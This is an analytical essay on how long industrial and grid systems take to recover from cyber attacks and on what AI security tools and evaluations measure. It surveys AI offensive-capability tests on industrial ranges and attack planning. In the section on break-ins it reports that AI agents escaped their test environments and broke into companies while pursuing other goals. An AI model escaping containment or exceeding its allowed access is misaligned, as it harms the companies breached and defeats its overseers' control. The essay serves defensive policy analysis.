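Before the Polish case, wind turbines had also kept generating after their owners lost contact with them in an earlier attack. On February 24, 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, a cyber attack disabled tens of thousands of modems on a European satellite network run by the US company Viasat. The US and European governments blamed Russia, and the main target was probably Ukrainian communications. But the German turbine manufacturer Enercon also used the network, and lost remote monitoring and control of about 5,800 wind turbines with a combined capacity of 11 GW.

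The turbines kept running automatically. Viasat stabilized the network within days, but customers whose modems no longer worked needed another way to connect. By the end of March, about five weeks after the attack, Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems to its distributors. In April, almost eight weeks after the attack, Enercon announced that more than 95% of the affected turbines were back online.

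Viasat said that the modems had no physical damage and that a factory reset could restore them. It shipped new ones because that was faster for many customers. The modems were mass-produced, so nobody had to wait for a manufacturer to design one. Recovery took time because working devices had to reach thousands of places, some of them remote.

Recovery time for control devices therefore depends on how many sites need repair. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company has five repair crews and each site takes one crew two days. Once the parts arrive, replacing the controllers takes 12 days for 30 sites and 120 days for 300. Hiring more crews would shorten that, but it would hardly speed up the replacement of a large transformer, because installation takes only a few weeks of the two or three years required.

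A list that ranks devices by how long one of them takes to replace would understate the recovery time after an attack that disables many at once. Replacing a single controller might take two days, far less than a transformer, but replacing the same controller at 300 sites could take four months of work.

### Ukraine, 2015 and 2016

Customers lost power in the two best-known attacks on Ukraine's grid. In the first, on December 23, 2015, attackers cut off about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity companies. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) reports that the attackers disconnected 30 substations at one company for three hours. LMU's *OT Security Notes* (2026), from a university course, give one to six hours for the attack as a whole.

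Workers restored power by driving to the substations and manually closing the circuit breakers, the large switches that connect the lines. They could do this because the equipment allowed it and the companies had enough people who knew how.

The control systems took much longer. According to a US government report cited by NDTV, the affected sites were still running "under constrained operations" more than two months later. Kim Zetter reported in *Wired* that devices at 16 substations no longer responded to remote commands, so workers still had to operate the breakers there by hand. According to the course notes, full recovery of the computer systems took months.

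Replacing the equipment took two months, at least 240 times as long as the longest outage. The three companies spent much of that winter without normal control of their grids, when another attack or a storm would have been harder to handle. The attack seems comparable to a bad storm if measured only by how long it took to restore service.

The second attack, on December 17, 2016, cut power to part of Kyiv for just over an hour. It affected a single transmission substation, and the lost power was about a fifth of the city's consumption that night. Engineers again switched to manual control. Public accounts mention no destroyed grid equipment.

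This outage was the shorter of the two, but it may have come closer to causing lasting damage. Joe Slowik, then an analyst at Dragos, argued in 2019 that the attackers meant the blackout to be the first step toward physically damaging transmission equipment, but made mistakes that prevented the damage. He inferred this from the attackers' software, since no damage occurred. If he is right, the attack was more dangerous than an hour-long outage suggests. Hurrying to restore power manually is also risky if operators don't know whether their protective devices still work.

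### Norsk Hydro and Colonial Pipeline

Ransomware has disrupted industrial companies for longer than either attack on Ukraine's grid left customers without power, even though the companies lost no machinery. On March 19, 2019, ransomware spread through the computers of Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminum producer with about 35,000 employees. The company refused to pay the ransom and rebuilt its systems from backups.

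Hydro's smelters kept running, with more manual work than usual. The business that shapes aluminum into parts for cars and buildings had to stop or slow many of its plants. After a week, most of that business was producing at 70 to 80% of its normal rate, but the unit that makes windows, doors and facades was almost at a standstill. Hydro estimated that the first week cost it 300 to 350 million kroner, around $40 million. Office systems took longer to restore, and the company postponed its first-quarter results from the end of April to early June.

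Some plants could keep working because people remembered how to run them without computers. The BBC reported that retired workers came back to help. A company can't count on having those people in another ten years.

Colonial Pipeline's 2021 shutdown lasted six days because it was unclear how far the malware had spread. According to TechRepublic's *Industrial Systems Under Siege*, the shutdown led to fuel shortages, higher prices and an emergency declaration that affected 17 states.

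The pipeline was back in service after six days, but drivers waited longer. Fuel moves through a pipeline at only about 5 miles an hour, and panic buying had emptied many filling stations, so thousands were still out of fuel several days after the restart. Restoration time therefore depends on where it is measured, and for a driver in the Carolinas it could be well over a week.

A faster way to confirm that the control systems were clean would have helped Colonial more than any spare equipment, and Hydro needed to rebuild computers. Neither company needed a new turbine or transformer.

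### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, malicious software that security researchers discovered in 2010, is the clearest public case of a cyber attack that destroyed industrial machines. It damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant that enriched uranium gas by spinning it at high speed. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that Stuxnet may have destroyed about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010.

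Iran replaced the damaged centrifuges within months. It built its own centrifuges, which often broke even without sabotage, so it already had spare parts and staff who routinely replaced broken machines. The plant's total output of enriched uranium kept rising through most of the period. International inspectors found that no centrifuges were enriching uranium on one day in November 2010, but enrichment resumed within about a week. The cause of the stoppage is not public.

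These times are rough because Iran didn't publish a repair log, and outsiders inferred the losses from inspectors' counts of installed machines. Still, Iran lost hundreds of specialized machines and recovered in months because it could make more of them quickly, which a utility can't do with large transformers.

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security reported in 2014 that a cyber attack on a steel mill had caused massive physical damage because workers could not shut down a blast furnace properly. The agency did not name the mill or say how long the repairs took.

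### How long plants can run by hand

Manual operation restored power in Ukraine and kept parts of Norsk Hydro working, but other companies may not be able to rely on it. In 2026, SANS, a cybersecurity training company, asked 696 industrial security practitioners whether their critical operations could run safely by hand for more than 48 hours without the central control system. Only 15% said they were fully capable of this, 34% said they were partially capable, and 40% did not know (Zorz, 2026, *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*). The remaining 11% presumably said no.

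The 40% is arguably the most worrying figure, because plant staff could find out by trying it, at least for a few hours. Many plants don't seem to practice with the right people. In a separate survey of security executives, IT security teams had to attend 83% of control-system drills, while plant managers and frontline operators had to attend only 58%.

The executives were much more confident than the practitioners. All the executives who answered expected production to continue if attackers fully compromised the company's office IT. Of these, 38% expected it to run indefinitely on isolated control systems, and 62% expected it to run for a time on manual controls.

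This contrast is weaker than it appears. Hinton (2026), in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*, points out that SANS doesn't say how many executives responded, and that the two surveys asked different questions. Executives were asked about losing office computers, and practitioners about losing the control system. A plant could easily withstand the first but not the second. Still, Colonial's six-day shutdown began with an attack on its office systems, so some of the executives' confidence may be misplaced.

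SANS also asked practitioners how quickly they could restore their most critical facility after an attack that required manual operation or a full rebuild of the control systems. Of those who answered, 27% said within a day, 25% said two to seven days and 13% didn't know. The remaining third or so presumably expected to need more than a week. Among organizations that test their plans every year and include control systems in their disaster planning, 46% expected to recover within a day.

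Testing may well help, but companies that test are probably also better funded and staffed. These figures are also forecasts, and people tend to be optimistic about recovery. Hinton cites a finding by Cohesity, a data backup company, that real recoveries take about twice as long as planned.

Reports of actual incidents are less encouraging. In the 2026 survey, at least 42% of ransomware incidents took a facility or system down for more than a week, including 31% that lasted 8 to 30 days and 11% that lasted one to three months. In the previous year's survey (SANS Institute, 2025), companies detected nearly half of all incidents within 24 hours, but almost one in five took more than a month to fix completely. Michael Hoffman, writing for SANS, concludes that companies are getting better at detecting incidents but are much worse at restoring operations safely and with confidence.

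Security vendors sponsored the 2026 survey, and companies that had serious incidents may be more likely to respond. In these answers, "system" could also mean a single server rather than a whole plant. But the surveys cover many more incidents than the famous cases, and suggest that recoveries of several weeks are fairly common.

The 2026 SANS survey suggests that control hardware can be slow to replace. SANS asked how long it would take to switch to a different automation vendor, and 42% of respondents said one to three years, 28% said three to five, and 6% said it would be impossible without rebuilding the facility. These times are similar to the wait for a large transformer.

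A planned switch to a new control system takes much more work than replacing a broken controller with the same model. But control equipment stays in service so long that the manufacturer may no longer sell that model when it breaks. If an attack ruined many old controllers and no one could supply more, the owner might have to redesign the control system around new equipment. A defender ranking equipment by replacement time should therefore check whether identical controllers are still available, as well as how long transformers and turbines take to replace.

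Losing key staff can also slow recovery. In the same survey, 68% said that losing one or two key employees would delay their response or put it at severe risk. A plant with enough spare parts might still recover slowly if the only engineer who understands the old controllers has retired.

### Has a cyber attack destroyed a large transformer?

No public account appears to describe a cyber attack that destroyed a large power transformer. The closest grid cases are probably the 2016 attack in Ukraine, if Slowik is right about its purpose, and the disabled relays in Poland. In a staged test in 2007, Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a diesel generator, showing that an attack through a control system could ruin heavy electrical equipment. That result may not apply to transformers, because their cores and windings, unlike a generator, have no moving parts.

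The absence of such a case is only somewhat reassuring, because there have been so few attacks. Suppose only the three grid attacks described here count, and each had the same independent chance of destroying a large transformer. Even if that chance were 63%, all three would leave the transformers intact about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). The true chance is almost certainly far lower, but the reasons for thinking so come from engineering and from knowledge of what attackers want, rather than from so few cases.

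The record is also selective. The attack on the smaller Polish heat plant would probably have been recorded as a contractor's mistake if CERT Polska had not known about the other attacks that day. Other plants may have restarted a turbine, blamed a technician and never learned the real cause. Companies that discover an attack may keep quiet about it, particularly if customers noticed nothing.

In wartime it can be hard to tell whether a cyber attack or a missile caused the damage. The security company Mandiant reported that a cyber attack caused a power outage in Ukraine in October 2022, at the same time as mass missile strikes. The time it took to restore power after both would be a poor measure of recovery from the cyber attack alone.

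A company usually announces when service is back, because its customers want to know, but it has little reason to announce when it installed its last replacement controller. Published accounts therefore omit equipment replacement times more often than service restoration times, even though a ranking by replacement time depends most on the former.

Past attackers may also have chosen not to cause the worst damage they could, or lacked the time or skill. Future attackers, including those with better AI tools, may not be limited in these ways. A defender can use these cases to see which parts of a recovery were slow, but not to estimate how long it would take to replace a transformer.

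| Incident | What stopped | When service returned | When equipment was fixed | What set the pace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stuxnet, Iran, about 2009–10 | About 1,000 centrifuges (estimate) | Overall production continued | Within months | Iran's own supply of centrifuges |
| Ukraine, 2015 | Power to about 225,000 customers | 1 to 6 hours | Not finished after two months | Crews restored power by hand, but control devices needed repair |
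| Ukraine, 2016 | Power to part of Kyiv | Just over an hour | No destroyed grid equipment reported | Manual switching |
| Norsk Hydro, 2019 | Much of its aluminum shaping business | Mostly 70–80% of normal output after a week | No machinery damage reported | Rebuilding computers |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | A major fuel pipeline | 6 days, and longer at filling stations | Nothing to replace | Uncertainty about how far the malware had spread |
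| Viasat, 2022 | Tens of thousands of modems, and remote control of 5,800 wind turbines | Turbines never stopped generating | Over 95% of turbines back online in about 8 weeks | Getting working devices to many sites |
| Poland, 2025: wind and solar farms | Remote control of about 30 sites | Generation never stopped | Not public | Not public, but some devices were beyond repair in the field |
| Poland, 2025: smaller heat plant | A steam turbine and water treatment | Short outage of unpublished length, with no loss of heat | Most controllers reloaded from backups, one never restarted | Prompt operators with usable backups |

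## What AI defense tools and evaluations measure

AI tools might have shortened some of these recoveries, for example by helping a company check sooner whether its control systems were clean. Their developers mostly measure other things, such as how many software flaws a tool finds or how much time it saves an analyst. A utility with a small AI budget will probably buy the tools that score well on those measures. The measures can therefore affect which systems the utility protects first, even if nobody chose them for that purpose.

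The tools mainly find and fix flaws, rank alerts, monitor OT networks for intruders, and model how one kind of infrastructure depends on another.

### Finding and fixing flaws

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing with 12 large technology companies on April 7, 2026, so that defenders could find and fix serious flaws before attackers had a model similar to Claude Mythos Preview. The model had already found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system often used for firewalls. According to CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, Anthropic offered $100 million in credits for the model to more than 150 companies and the US government.

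The program's published results are counts of flaws found and patched. AI may also help write the patches. Jim Zemlin of the Linux Foundation told the industry that Mythos Preview and similar models were writing workable patches, and Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux maintainer who had been skeptical, agreed that some were good. This could help a utility whose vendor takes months to produce a patch, although the utility would still need a maintenance window to install it.

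These flaw counts don't account for recovery time. A flaw in office software and a flaw in a device that protects a transformer each add one to the total. Recovery time could still affect which software people search first. Starting with operating systems and browsers makes sense if the goal is to protect as many users as possible, but old control software that only a few utilities run would then probably be searched late, even if the equipment it controls takes years to replace.

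After the launch, POWER advised utilities to list all their software and give priority to systems that connect office networks to control networks, because intruders are most likely to cross there. This ranks systems by breach likelihood, which is sensible because securing a single connection can protect everything behind it. But a utility with ten such connections and time to secure only three would need another way to choose among them. It could rank them by how long the equipment behind each would take to replace.

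### Ranking alerts

Security software produces more alerts and log entries than people can read, so companies use AI to pick out the ones that matter. Amazon Web Services says its system cut the time its engineers spend analyzing logs from an average of six hours to seven minutes.

The order in which people see alerts can matter a lot. The security company Palo Alto Networks cites research finding that in 75% of breaches, the victim's logs should have revealed the intruder, but the warning signs were scattered across separate tools and nobody acted in time. Palo Alto Networks and Amazon both sell security products. Amazon's figure also comes from a cloud business, which has far more log data than a typical substation.

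A faster response protects a machine only if it comes before the damage, so time saved is a poor measure of physical loss prevented. In a hypothetical attack that could ruin a machine 30 minutes after the first alert, cutting the response time from one hour to 10 minutes could prevent the loss, but cutting it from six hours to one hour would not, even though it saves more time.

Many alert tools let a company mark machines as critical so that their alerts appear first. A utility could use equipment replacement time to decide which machines to mark, without buying a new tool.

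### Watching OT networks

The US Department of Energy has several AI projects for monitoring the grid. One of them, Communications and Cybersecurity for the Energy Edge (C2E2) from Sandia National Laboratories, uses large language models and automatically prepares grid data for analysis, according to the department's *CESER and Sandia National Lab are Using AI* (2026) (CESER is its energy security office). C2E2 lets utility operators detect a cyber threat and locate its source.

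Locating the source is probably the part most relevant to recovery. A tool that showed within hours how far the malware had spread could have shortened Colonial Pipeline's shutdown a lot. But the department describes C2E2's benefits as detection and location, not shorter outages.

C2E2 is part of the AI-FORTS program. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence For Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems* divides the program into three pillars, the first of which is defending energy systems against attackers who use AI. SecurityWeek lists two other aims: using AI to improve supply chain testing, and securing the AI systems that operate or defend the grid. Sandia National Laboratories' *Multiple teams receive funding to protect energy infrastructure against AI-enabled threats* describes four more projects, which are meant to produce connected tools for detection, response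 and evaluation.

The U.S. Department of Energy's 2027 budget request lists recovery from attacks as an aim, alongside detecting, responding to and mitigating them. MeriTalk reports that the proposal would move research money from traditional cybersecurity to AI. Fitzsimmons, the department's acting under secretary, told CyberScoop that AI-FORTS was "prioritizing AI for cyber defense" because attackers were investing in AI too.

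CESER's plan also sets a target of completing two new security tools a year for five years, for companies to adopt, according to SecurityWeek. Meeting it would produce ten tools, but that count wouldn't show whether any of them had shortened an outage.

Another target is to rank and harden, within two years, the energy infrastructure that serves national security sites. This ranks infrastructure by consequence, because it starts from who would lose power. SecurityWeek's description of the target doesn't mention recovery time, but it could be part of the ranking, since a military base with a month of backup fuel can tolerate a much longer repair than one with two days' worth.

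### Modeling what depends on what

In November 2026, Energy Department officials said that AI was helping them find weaknesses in the grid and model how critical systems depend on one another, according to Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026). The department's Argonne National Laboratory studies how the grid both supports and relies on water, wastewater, communications and transportation systems.

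Sandia Lab News (2026) gives an example of how losses spread. Without electricity, filling stations can't pump fuel and shops can't keep food cold. Trucks then stop for lack of fuel, so shops also run short of food. The fuel shortage can in turn affect the grid, because repair crews and backup generators need fuel.

These models are meant to predict which services will fail after a loss, so they address consequences more directly than the other tools do. Recovery time is also most useful in these models. For example, if a water plant has enough generator fuel for three days, its customers would keep their water through a two-day blackout but lose it during a four-day one. A model that left out service restoration time would treat the two blackouts alike.

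A blackout model accounts for equipment replacement time only if the modeler asks which blackouts broken hardware would prolong. Replacement time also matters after power returns, because a grid still missing a transformer is more likely to have a second blackout, and by then a water plant may have used up its backup fuel.

*Revolutionizing energy grid maintenance* describes another Argonne National Laboratory AI tool, this one for maintenance, that uses sensor data to estimate how much useful life a piece of grid equipment has left. If a transformer has two years left and a new one takes 128 weeks to arrive, the owner is already about 24 weeks late in ordering. The tool forecasts wear and can't predict an attack, but its estimates could help a utility decide which spares to buy first. Those spares would also be useful after an attack.

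### Who gets access

A government that pays for AI tools also has to decide who gets them. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, set up a central channel for infrastructure operators to work with the government and AI companies to patch flaws before attackers exploit them. S&P Global (2026) reports that the order also directed federal agencies to help operators get AI security tools, and that it covers rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

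Those organizations may struggle to pay for such tools themselves. Choosing recipients this way may happen to match a choice based on recovery time fairly well, because small public utilities have less access to shared spare transformers, but it uses neither recovery time nor breach likelihood as a criterion.

On July 14, the White House launched a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle under the same order. It uses advanced models, including Mythos, to give defenders "prioritized and actionable" information about threats and fixes. S&P Global's account doesn't give the basis for the priorities. If Gold Eagle produces a single ranking of flaws for the whole country, equipment replacement time would be hard to factor in because it depends on each site's hardware and spares.

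Access alone may not help much. Michael Coe of the American Public Power Association, which represents local utilities, told S&P Global that the industry must be able to produce and carry out fixes as quickly as AI finds problems. His association also runs an Energy Department-funded program that assesses utilities' security and awards them diamond, platinum or gold status. Recognizing good security practices is useful, but a utility could have them and still have no spare transformer.

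In August, more than 100 technology, security and financial companies signed an open letter asking for infrastructure operators to get wider access to defensive AI. IANS's *AI Defense Open Letter Highlights Critical Infrastructure Readiness Gap* (2026) reports that the research firm's own experts thought training people and getting the security basics right was the harder problem. This seems right for OT, where patching a controller often requires scheduling a shutdown first.

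### What evaluations count

Evaluations of AI in cybersecurity usually measure one of three things. The simplest is the share of separate tasks that a model solves. Many of these are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model retrieves a hidden piece of text to show that it has broken into a practice system. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that Mythos Preview solved 73% of its expert-level tasks. CSIS cites this figure as a sign of how much AI will change cyber conflict. The result dates from the model's release in the spring, so it probably understates what the best models can do now.

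Solving separate tasks is easier than carrying out a whole attack, so AISI also tests models on ranges, simulated networks where a model has to complete many steps in order. It scores each model by the number of steps completed. In March 2026, AISI's researchers published results for a corporate network with 32 steps and an industrial control system with seven. The best attempt on the corporate network completed 22 steps. On the industrial system, the newest models averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 steps, and none got past the third.

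A month later, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had completed the corporate network range in 3 of 10 attempts. These ranges had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so success there doesn't show Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended company.

Step counts track a model's progress through an industrial range, but they are a poor measure of physical loss. The early steps bring the model closer to the equipment without affecting it, so a model that completes six of seven steps may cause no more physical harm than one that completes two. The seventh step could matter more than the other six combined.

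Glasswing uses the third count, flaws found or patched. This count is closer to real defensive work than the other two because fixing a flaw removes a weakness. But it depends heavily on how much software people search and how many old flaws that software contains, so a large total may mean that the model is good, that the software is bad, or both.

### Recent tests on industrial systems

Results on industrial systems have improved a lot since March. In October 2026, the consulting firm Booz Allen published tests from an isolated laboratory with OT equipment. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the AI models met every objective in all eight scenarios. Starting from a compromised device at the edge of the network, they reached the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. They also moved physical equipment and adapted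 when blocked.

Eight scenarios in one company's laboratory can't show how often such an attack would succeed at a working plant. The attack's speed may be the more useful result, because if intruders can reach the control network in 16 minutes, a utility that reviews its alerts the next morning will usually be too late to prevent damage. POWER reports that the average company takes days to detect an intrusion.

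Moving equipment also does not necessarily destroy it. A motor that starts at the wrong time may do no harm, ruin a batch of product or injure someone. The published results show that the models could control the equipment, which is necessary to cause damage this way, but they do not show how long a plant would take to recover.

A larger evaluation, from the security company Frenos, covered planning attacks rather than carrying them out. In *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, Sabin (2026) describes nearly 17,000 tests of 10 AI models, including 2,520 attempts to write a complete plan for attacking an industrial system. The models received information about possible targets and had to work out the steps to a given objective.

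| Models | Share of attempts that produced a successful plan |
| --- | --- |
| The three best of the 10 | About 90% |
| Strongest foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Three models that Frenos considered to be at the frontier | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Strongest US open-weight model | 5.2% |

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. Its score matters because the developer can't withdraw the model or watch how people use it. Frenos found that the strongest foreign open-weight model did better than three models it considered more advanced.

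That is a strange result. If the attempts were split evenly, each model had about 250, too many for chance to explain differences this large. Some of the advanced models may have refused to help with an attack, which would lower their scores even if they were no less capable. Frenos didn't name the models, so outsiders can't easily check this.

The scores could also be too low. Harry Thomas, a founder of Frenos, said the researchers used a fairly simple setup and that better software around the models could have raised the scores. But a plan that works on paper could fail at a real site, where the equipment may differ from its documentation and the staff may notice something odd. Frenos sells security for industrial systems, so it has an interest in alarming results, though it published the low scores as well as the high ones.

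Almost all of these tests measure how well a model attacks. They can help a defender estimate breach likelihood, because they show how many attackers might soon be capable of an attack that once required experts. They don't identify the equipment whose loss would harm a utility most.

### Do any evaluations measure physical loss?

None of these evaluations scores a defender by how long an outage lasts or how much equipment survives. The closest public example may be Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions, started by the French grid operator RTE, in which AI agents run a simulated grid. In one part of the 2020 competition, an opponent repeatedly disconnected power lines, and the score included the cost of blackouts.

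That comes close to scoring a defender by outages. But the agents acted as grid operators and had no computers to protect from intruders. The opponent only disconnected lines and destroyed nothing, so equipment replacement time was not a factor.

Researchers could perhaps run such an evaluation on Stormbreaker, a testbed the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) announced in July with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. It is meant for testing language models and AI agents in power systems and OT environments. It builds on Mjölnir, an earlier testbed the department designed to help utilities and technology companies check whether the AI models they use are secure and reliable. Reliability matters for recovery too, because an AI agent that mistakenly shuts down a healthy plant causes an outage without any attacker.

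The usual scores can hide large differences in loss. Suppose two AI defenders each stop 9 of 10 simulated attacks, so both score 90%. The first misses an attack that forces staff to restart a computer, which takes an hour. The second misses one that ruins a transformer, which takes 132 weeks to replace.

Sabin notes that industrial systems can be sensitive to unexpected traffic and commands, so even a failed attack might disrupt a plant. A test that records only success or failure would score that attack as zero even if it disrupted the plant.

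Equipment loss can be a side effect of testing. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars* that an AI-assisted experiment by the security company Forescout left a real industrial controller permanently unusable. The researchers lost only one device and presumably had others, but a plant might not have a spare.

An AI defense tool that tests controllers for flaws could break one, even if the people using it mean well. It makes sense to run such tests on a spare device in a laboratory, particularly when the working one would be hard to replace.

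A test that scores physical loss would be difficult to build. Outage length is the easier part, because a simulator can track which customers have power and for how long. The simulated length would still depend on how quickly the designers assume crews can reach a substation and whether its breakers still work by hand.

Equipment replacement time is harder to measure because a simulator can't calculate it, so the designers have to enter a figure for each transformer or controller, such as the 128-week average or a supplier's quote. An evaluation could then show whether an AI defender protects the equipment with the longest replacement times, but not whether those times are right. If the designers overlooked a site's spare, a defender could score highly for protecting the wrong transformer.

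The simulator would also need to predict when equipment breaks. Existing ranges can show that a model reached a controller, but whether misusing that controller would ruin a machine depends on the machine's protective devices and physical limits. Testing this by destroying real equipment, as Idaho National Laboratory did with its diesel generator, is expensive, and would be even more so with large transformers.

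Existing tests can show that a particular kind of attack is possible and how quickly a model might carry it out, but they can't measure how likely anyone is to try it or how many weeks of recovery a given defense would save.

### Two recent reports on resilience

Some policy groups now want AI security to give more weight to resilience, the ability to keep working through a disruption or recover from it. The Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group whose members include security vendors, published a report on November 17, 2026, after four roundtables with nearly 70 people from infrastructure sectors, government and the security field. In its summary of the report, *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, the group argues that resilience should be a central objective of US policy on AI security.

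The coalition makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration on basic cybersecurity, the use of AI to defend OT, and resilience during disruptions. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security*, mentions stronger requirements for manufacturers to build in security, more money for operators that can't afford security, and protection for old systems that can't be patched. The coalition also cites the SANS survey on how long plants can run by hand.

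Protecting old, unpatchable systems would also protect some equipment that is slow to replace, since the manufacturer may have stopped making the parts. But a new transformer with modern controls could take three years to replace, while a utility might be able to swap an old controller in an afternoon if it has kept a spare.

John Strand, who owns the security company Black Hills Information Security, told The IT Nerd that everything in reports like this is good advice, but the industry needed it 15 or 20 years ago. He thinks their recommendations often ignore how hard it is to replace old systems, or even to separate them from the rest of a network without causing serious problems. His objection also applies to priorities, because deciding to protect an old control system first doesn't help a utility much if it can't safely change anything about that system.

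In a separate paper in October, the coalition urged CISA to set baseline security rules for OT that federal agencies own. Greig (2026), in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*, reports that the coalition cited recent attacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 states. Unlike ranking, baseline rules require every agency to meet the same minimum. They could prevent many simple attacks, but an agency that can't do everything at once would still have to decide where to start.

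*Load-Bearing*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), is more concerned with failures of AI itself. It argues that US infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than anyone is managing the risks. It compares this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, which has left them struggling with cyber threats ever since. It contrasts a bank, where a failed AI model might give a customer a needless fraud alert, with a utility, where a failed AI-enabled control system could leave people without power or water.

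AI in turn depends on infrastructure, because its data centers need electricity, water and communications. If a utility relies on a remote AI service to restore power, the same blackout could take down that service.

Pendleton and colleagues want companies and governments to apply established methods for managing risky technology now, while the systems are still being built and changes are relatively cheap. They expect AI to replace some human workers, which would leave fewer chances for people to step in when something goes wrong. This could directly slow the restoration of service. Ukraine's crews restored power in 2015 by closing breakers by hand, and a utility that had replaced such people with AI might take much longer.

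The coalition's summary and the Carnegie paper's preface both treat resilience as a goal for infrastructure as a whole. That goal would support spending more on backups, spares and manual operation, but it doesn't determine which system an AI tool should protect first. Neither text recommends that defenders set priorities by recovery time.

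## Arguments for and against putting recovery time first

No single source seems to make the whole case for setting AI defense priorities by recovery time, but several recent statements supply parts of it. Put together, the case has four premises:

1. AI makes break-ins cheaper and their likelihood harder to estimate.
2. Recovery times are better known than likelihoods, and range from hours to years.
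3. The harm from losing a system grows with the time it takes to recover.
4. Extra digital defense of the equipment that is slowest to replace prevents much of that harm.

The first three are partly true. The fourth has almost no direct evidence, and the first premise, in its strongest form, counts against it.

### Are break-ins cheaper and harder to predict?

Micah Steffenson, who manages research on cyber-enabled sabotage at Idaho National Laboratory, writes in *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it* that for three decades defenders have caught up each time attackers found a new technique. He doubts this can continue, because AI gives many more people skills that once required a government's resources and months of preparation. His laboratory developed CCE, so he has an interest in persuading readers that digital defense isn't enough.

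Leo Simonovich, who heads industrial cybersecurity at Siemens Energy, summed up the problem in POWER in August 2026 as "minutes to exploit, months to recover." He was writing after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their test environments and broken into several companies. Nobody seems to have told the agents to attack these companies, and they did it as a side effect of pursuing another goal. Siemens Energy sells industrial security services and makes transformers, so it could gain from concern about both fast attacks and slow recovery.

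Those escapes are good evidence that the likelihood of a breach has become harder to estimate. Forecasters usually start from what attackers have exploited before, or from who would want to attack. An AI agent that breaks in by accident has no motive to analyze, and there are few past cases to learn from.

Nick Andersen, the acting director of CISA, told a conference in June that "we are going to see an adversarial disruption of our critical infrastructure," according to Cybersecurity Dive. Andersen also has an interest in giving such warnings, since his agency lost about a third of its workforce in the first year of the second Trump administration and is trying to hire hundreds of people, as MeriTalk reports.

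His prediction is probably right, but it doesn't help much with ranking sites. If 1,000 sites each had an independent 1% chance of a serious disruption, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.9%. Even when a disruption somewhere is nearly certain, some sites could be far more exposed than others.

Incidents seem to be getting more common. In the SANS survey of industrial security practitioners, 34% reported an incident in the past year, up from 22% a year earlier, according to Hinton. The survey doesn't show how much of the increase is due to AI.

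More attacks wouldn't necessarily make ranking systems by breach likelihood less useful. If AI made every system ten times as likely to be breached, the order would stay the same. The additional attacks would also produce data that could make common attacks easier to predict. Recovery time becomes more important only if AI makes breach estimates less reliable or narrows the differences between systems. For example, if two systems' chances of a breach rose from 2% and 20% to 90% and 99%, likelihood would hardly distinguish them.

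The likelihood of exploitation still seems predictable for ordinary software flaws. The newest version of EPSS predicts exploitation better than the previous one, and attackers had used only about 1% of AI-discovered flaws by July. In the SANS survey, 31% of incidents involved stolen credentials that worked on both office and industrial systems, and 24% involved an exploited firewall or similar device at the edge of the network. A defender who ignored likelihood would lose useful information about where intruders get in.

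The premise is much stronger for attacks that destroy heavy equipment. There has never been a good record of these attacks, and the few known cases come from a time when they required rare expertise.

### How well does anyone know recovery times?

One argument for putting recovery time first is that it is easier to estimate than the likelihood of an attack. Published lead times for large transformers run from about one year to six. An owner can narrow that range by asking a manufacturer for a quote, but has no similar way to narrow down the chance that an intruder will destroy a transformer.

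The evidence that cyber incidents in general take months to recover from is weaker. Siemens Energy's *State of OT cybersecurity for energy and related industries*, a survey with the Ponemon Institute, found an average recovery time of seven months. The survey relied on practitioners' own assessments (World Economic Forum, 2025).

SANS got very different answers in its 2025 survey. Dragos' *SANS State of OT Security 2025* reports that 22% of incidents took two to seven days to fix completely, and 19% took more than a month. For those figures to give an average of seven months, the slowest 19% would need to average about 33 months each, even if every other incident took a full month:

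0.81 × 1 + 0.19 × 33 ≈ 7 months

That seems implausible, so the two surveys probably measured different things. One company might count an incident as over when production resumes, and another when it has replaced the last old computer.

The SANS Institute reports that companies contained 55% of incidents within 48 hours, but could restart safely only after checking the state of each device and the physical process it controls. These checks explain part of the delay, and a manufacturer's lead time doesn't include them.

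The second premise therefore holds for transformers, and perhaps for other equipment that utilities order often enough to have recent quotes. It is doubtful for the controllers and relays around them, since no replacement times are public even for the well-documented attack in Poland. A utility could find out its own times by asking suppliers and practicing repairs, but it has no similar way to find out how likely a rare attack is.

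### Does harm grow with duration?

Longer outages usually do more harm to customers without power. In 2003, about 50 million people in the northeastern United States and Canada lost power, many for at least 29 hours. The blackout cost less than $10 billion, or at most about $200 per person, according to figures in *Lights Out* (Johansmeyer, 2025). After Hurricane Ida in 2021, more than a million households in Louisiana had no power for over a week in extreme heat. More than 80 people died from direct and indirect causes, including heat exhaustion. The storm itself, rather than the outage, caused some of those deaths, but a week without cooling in August is clearly more dangerous than a day.

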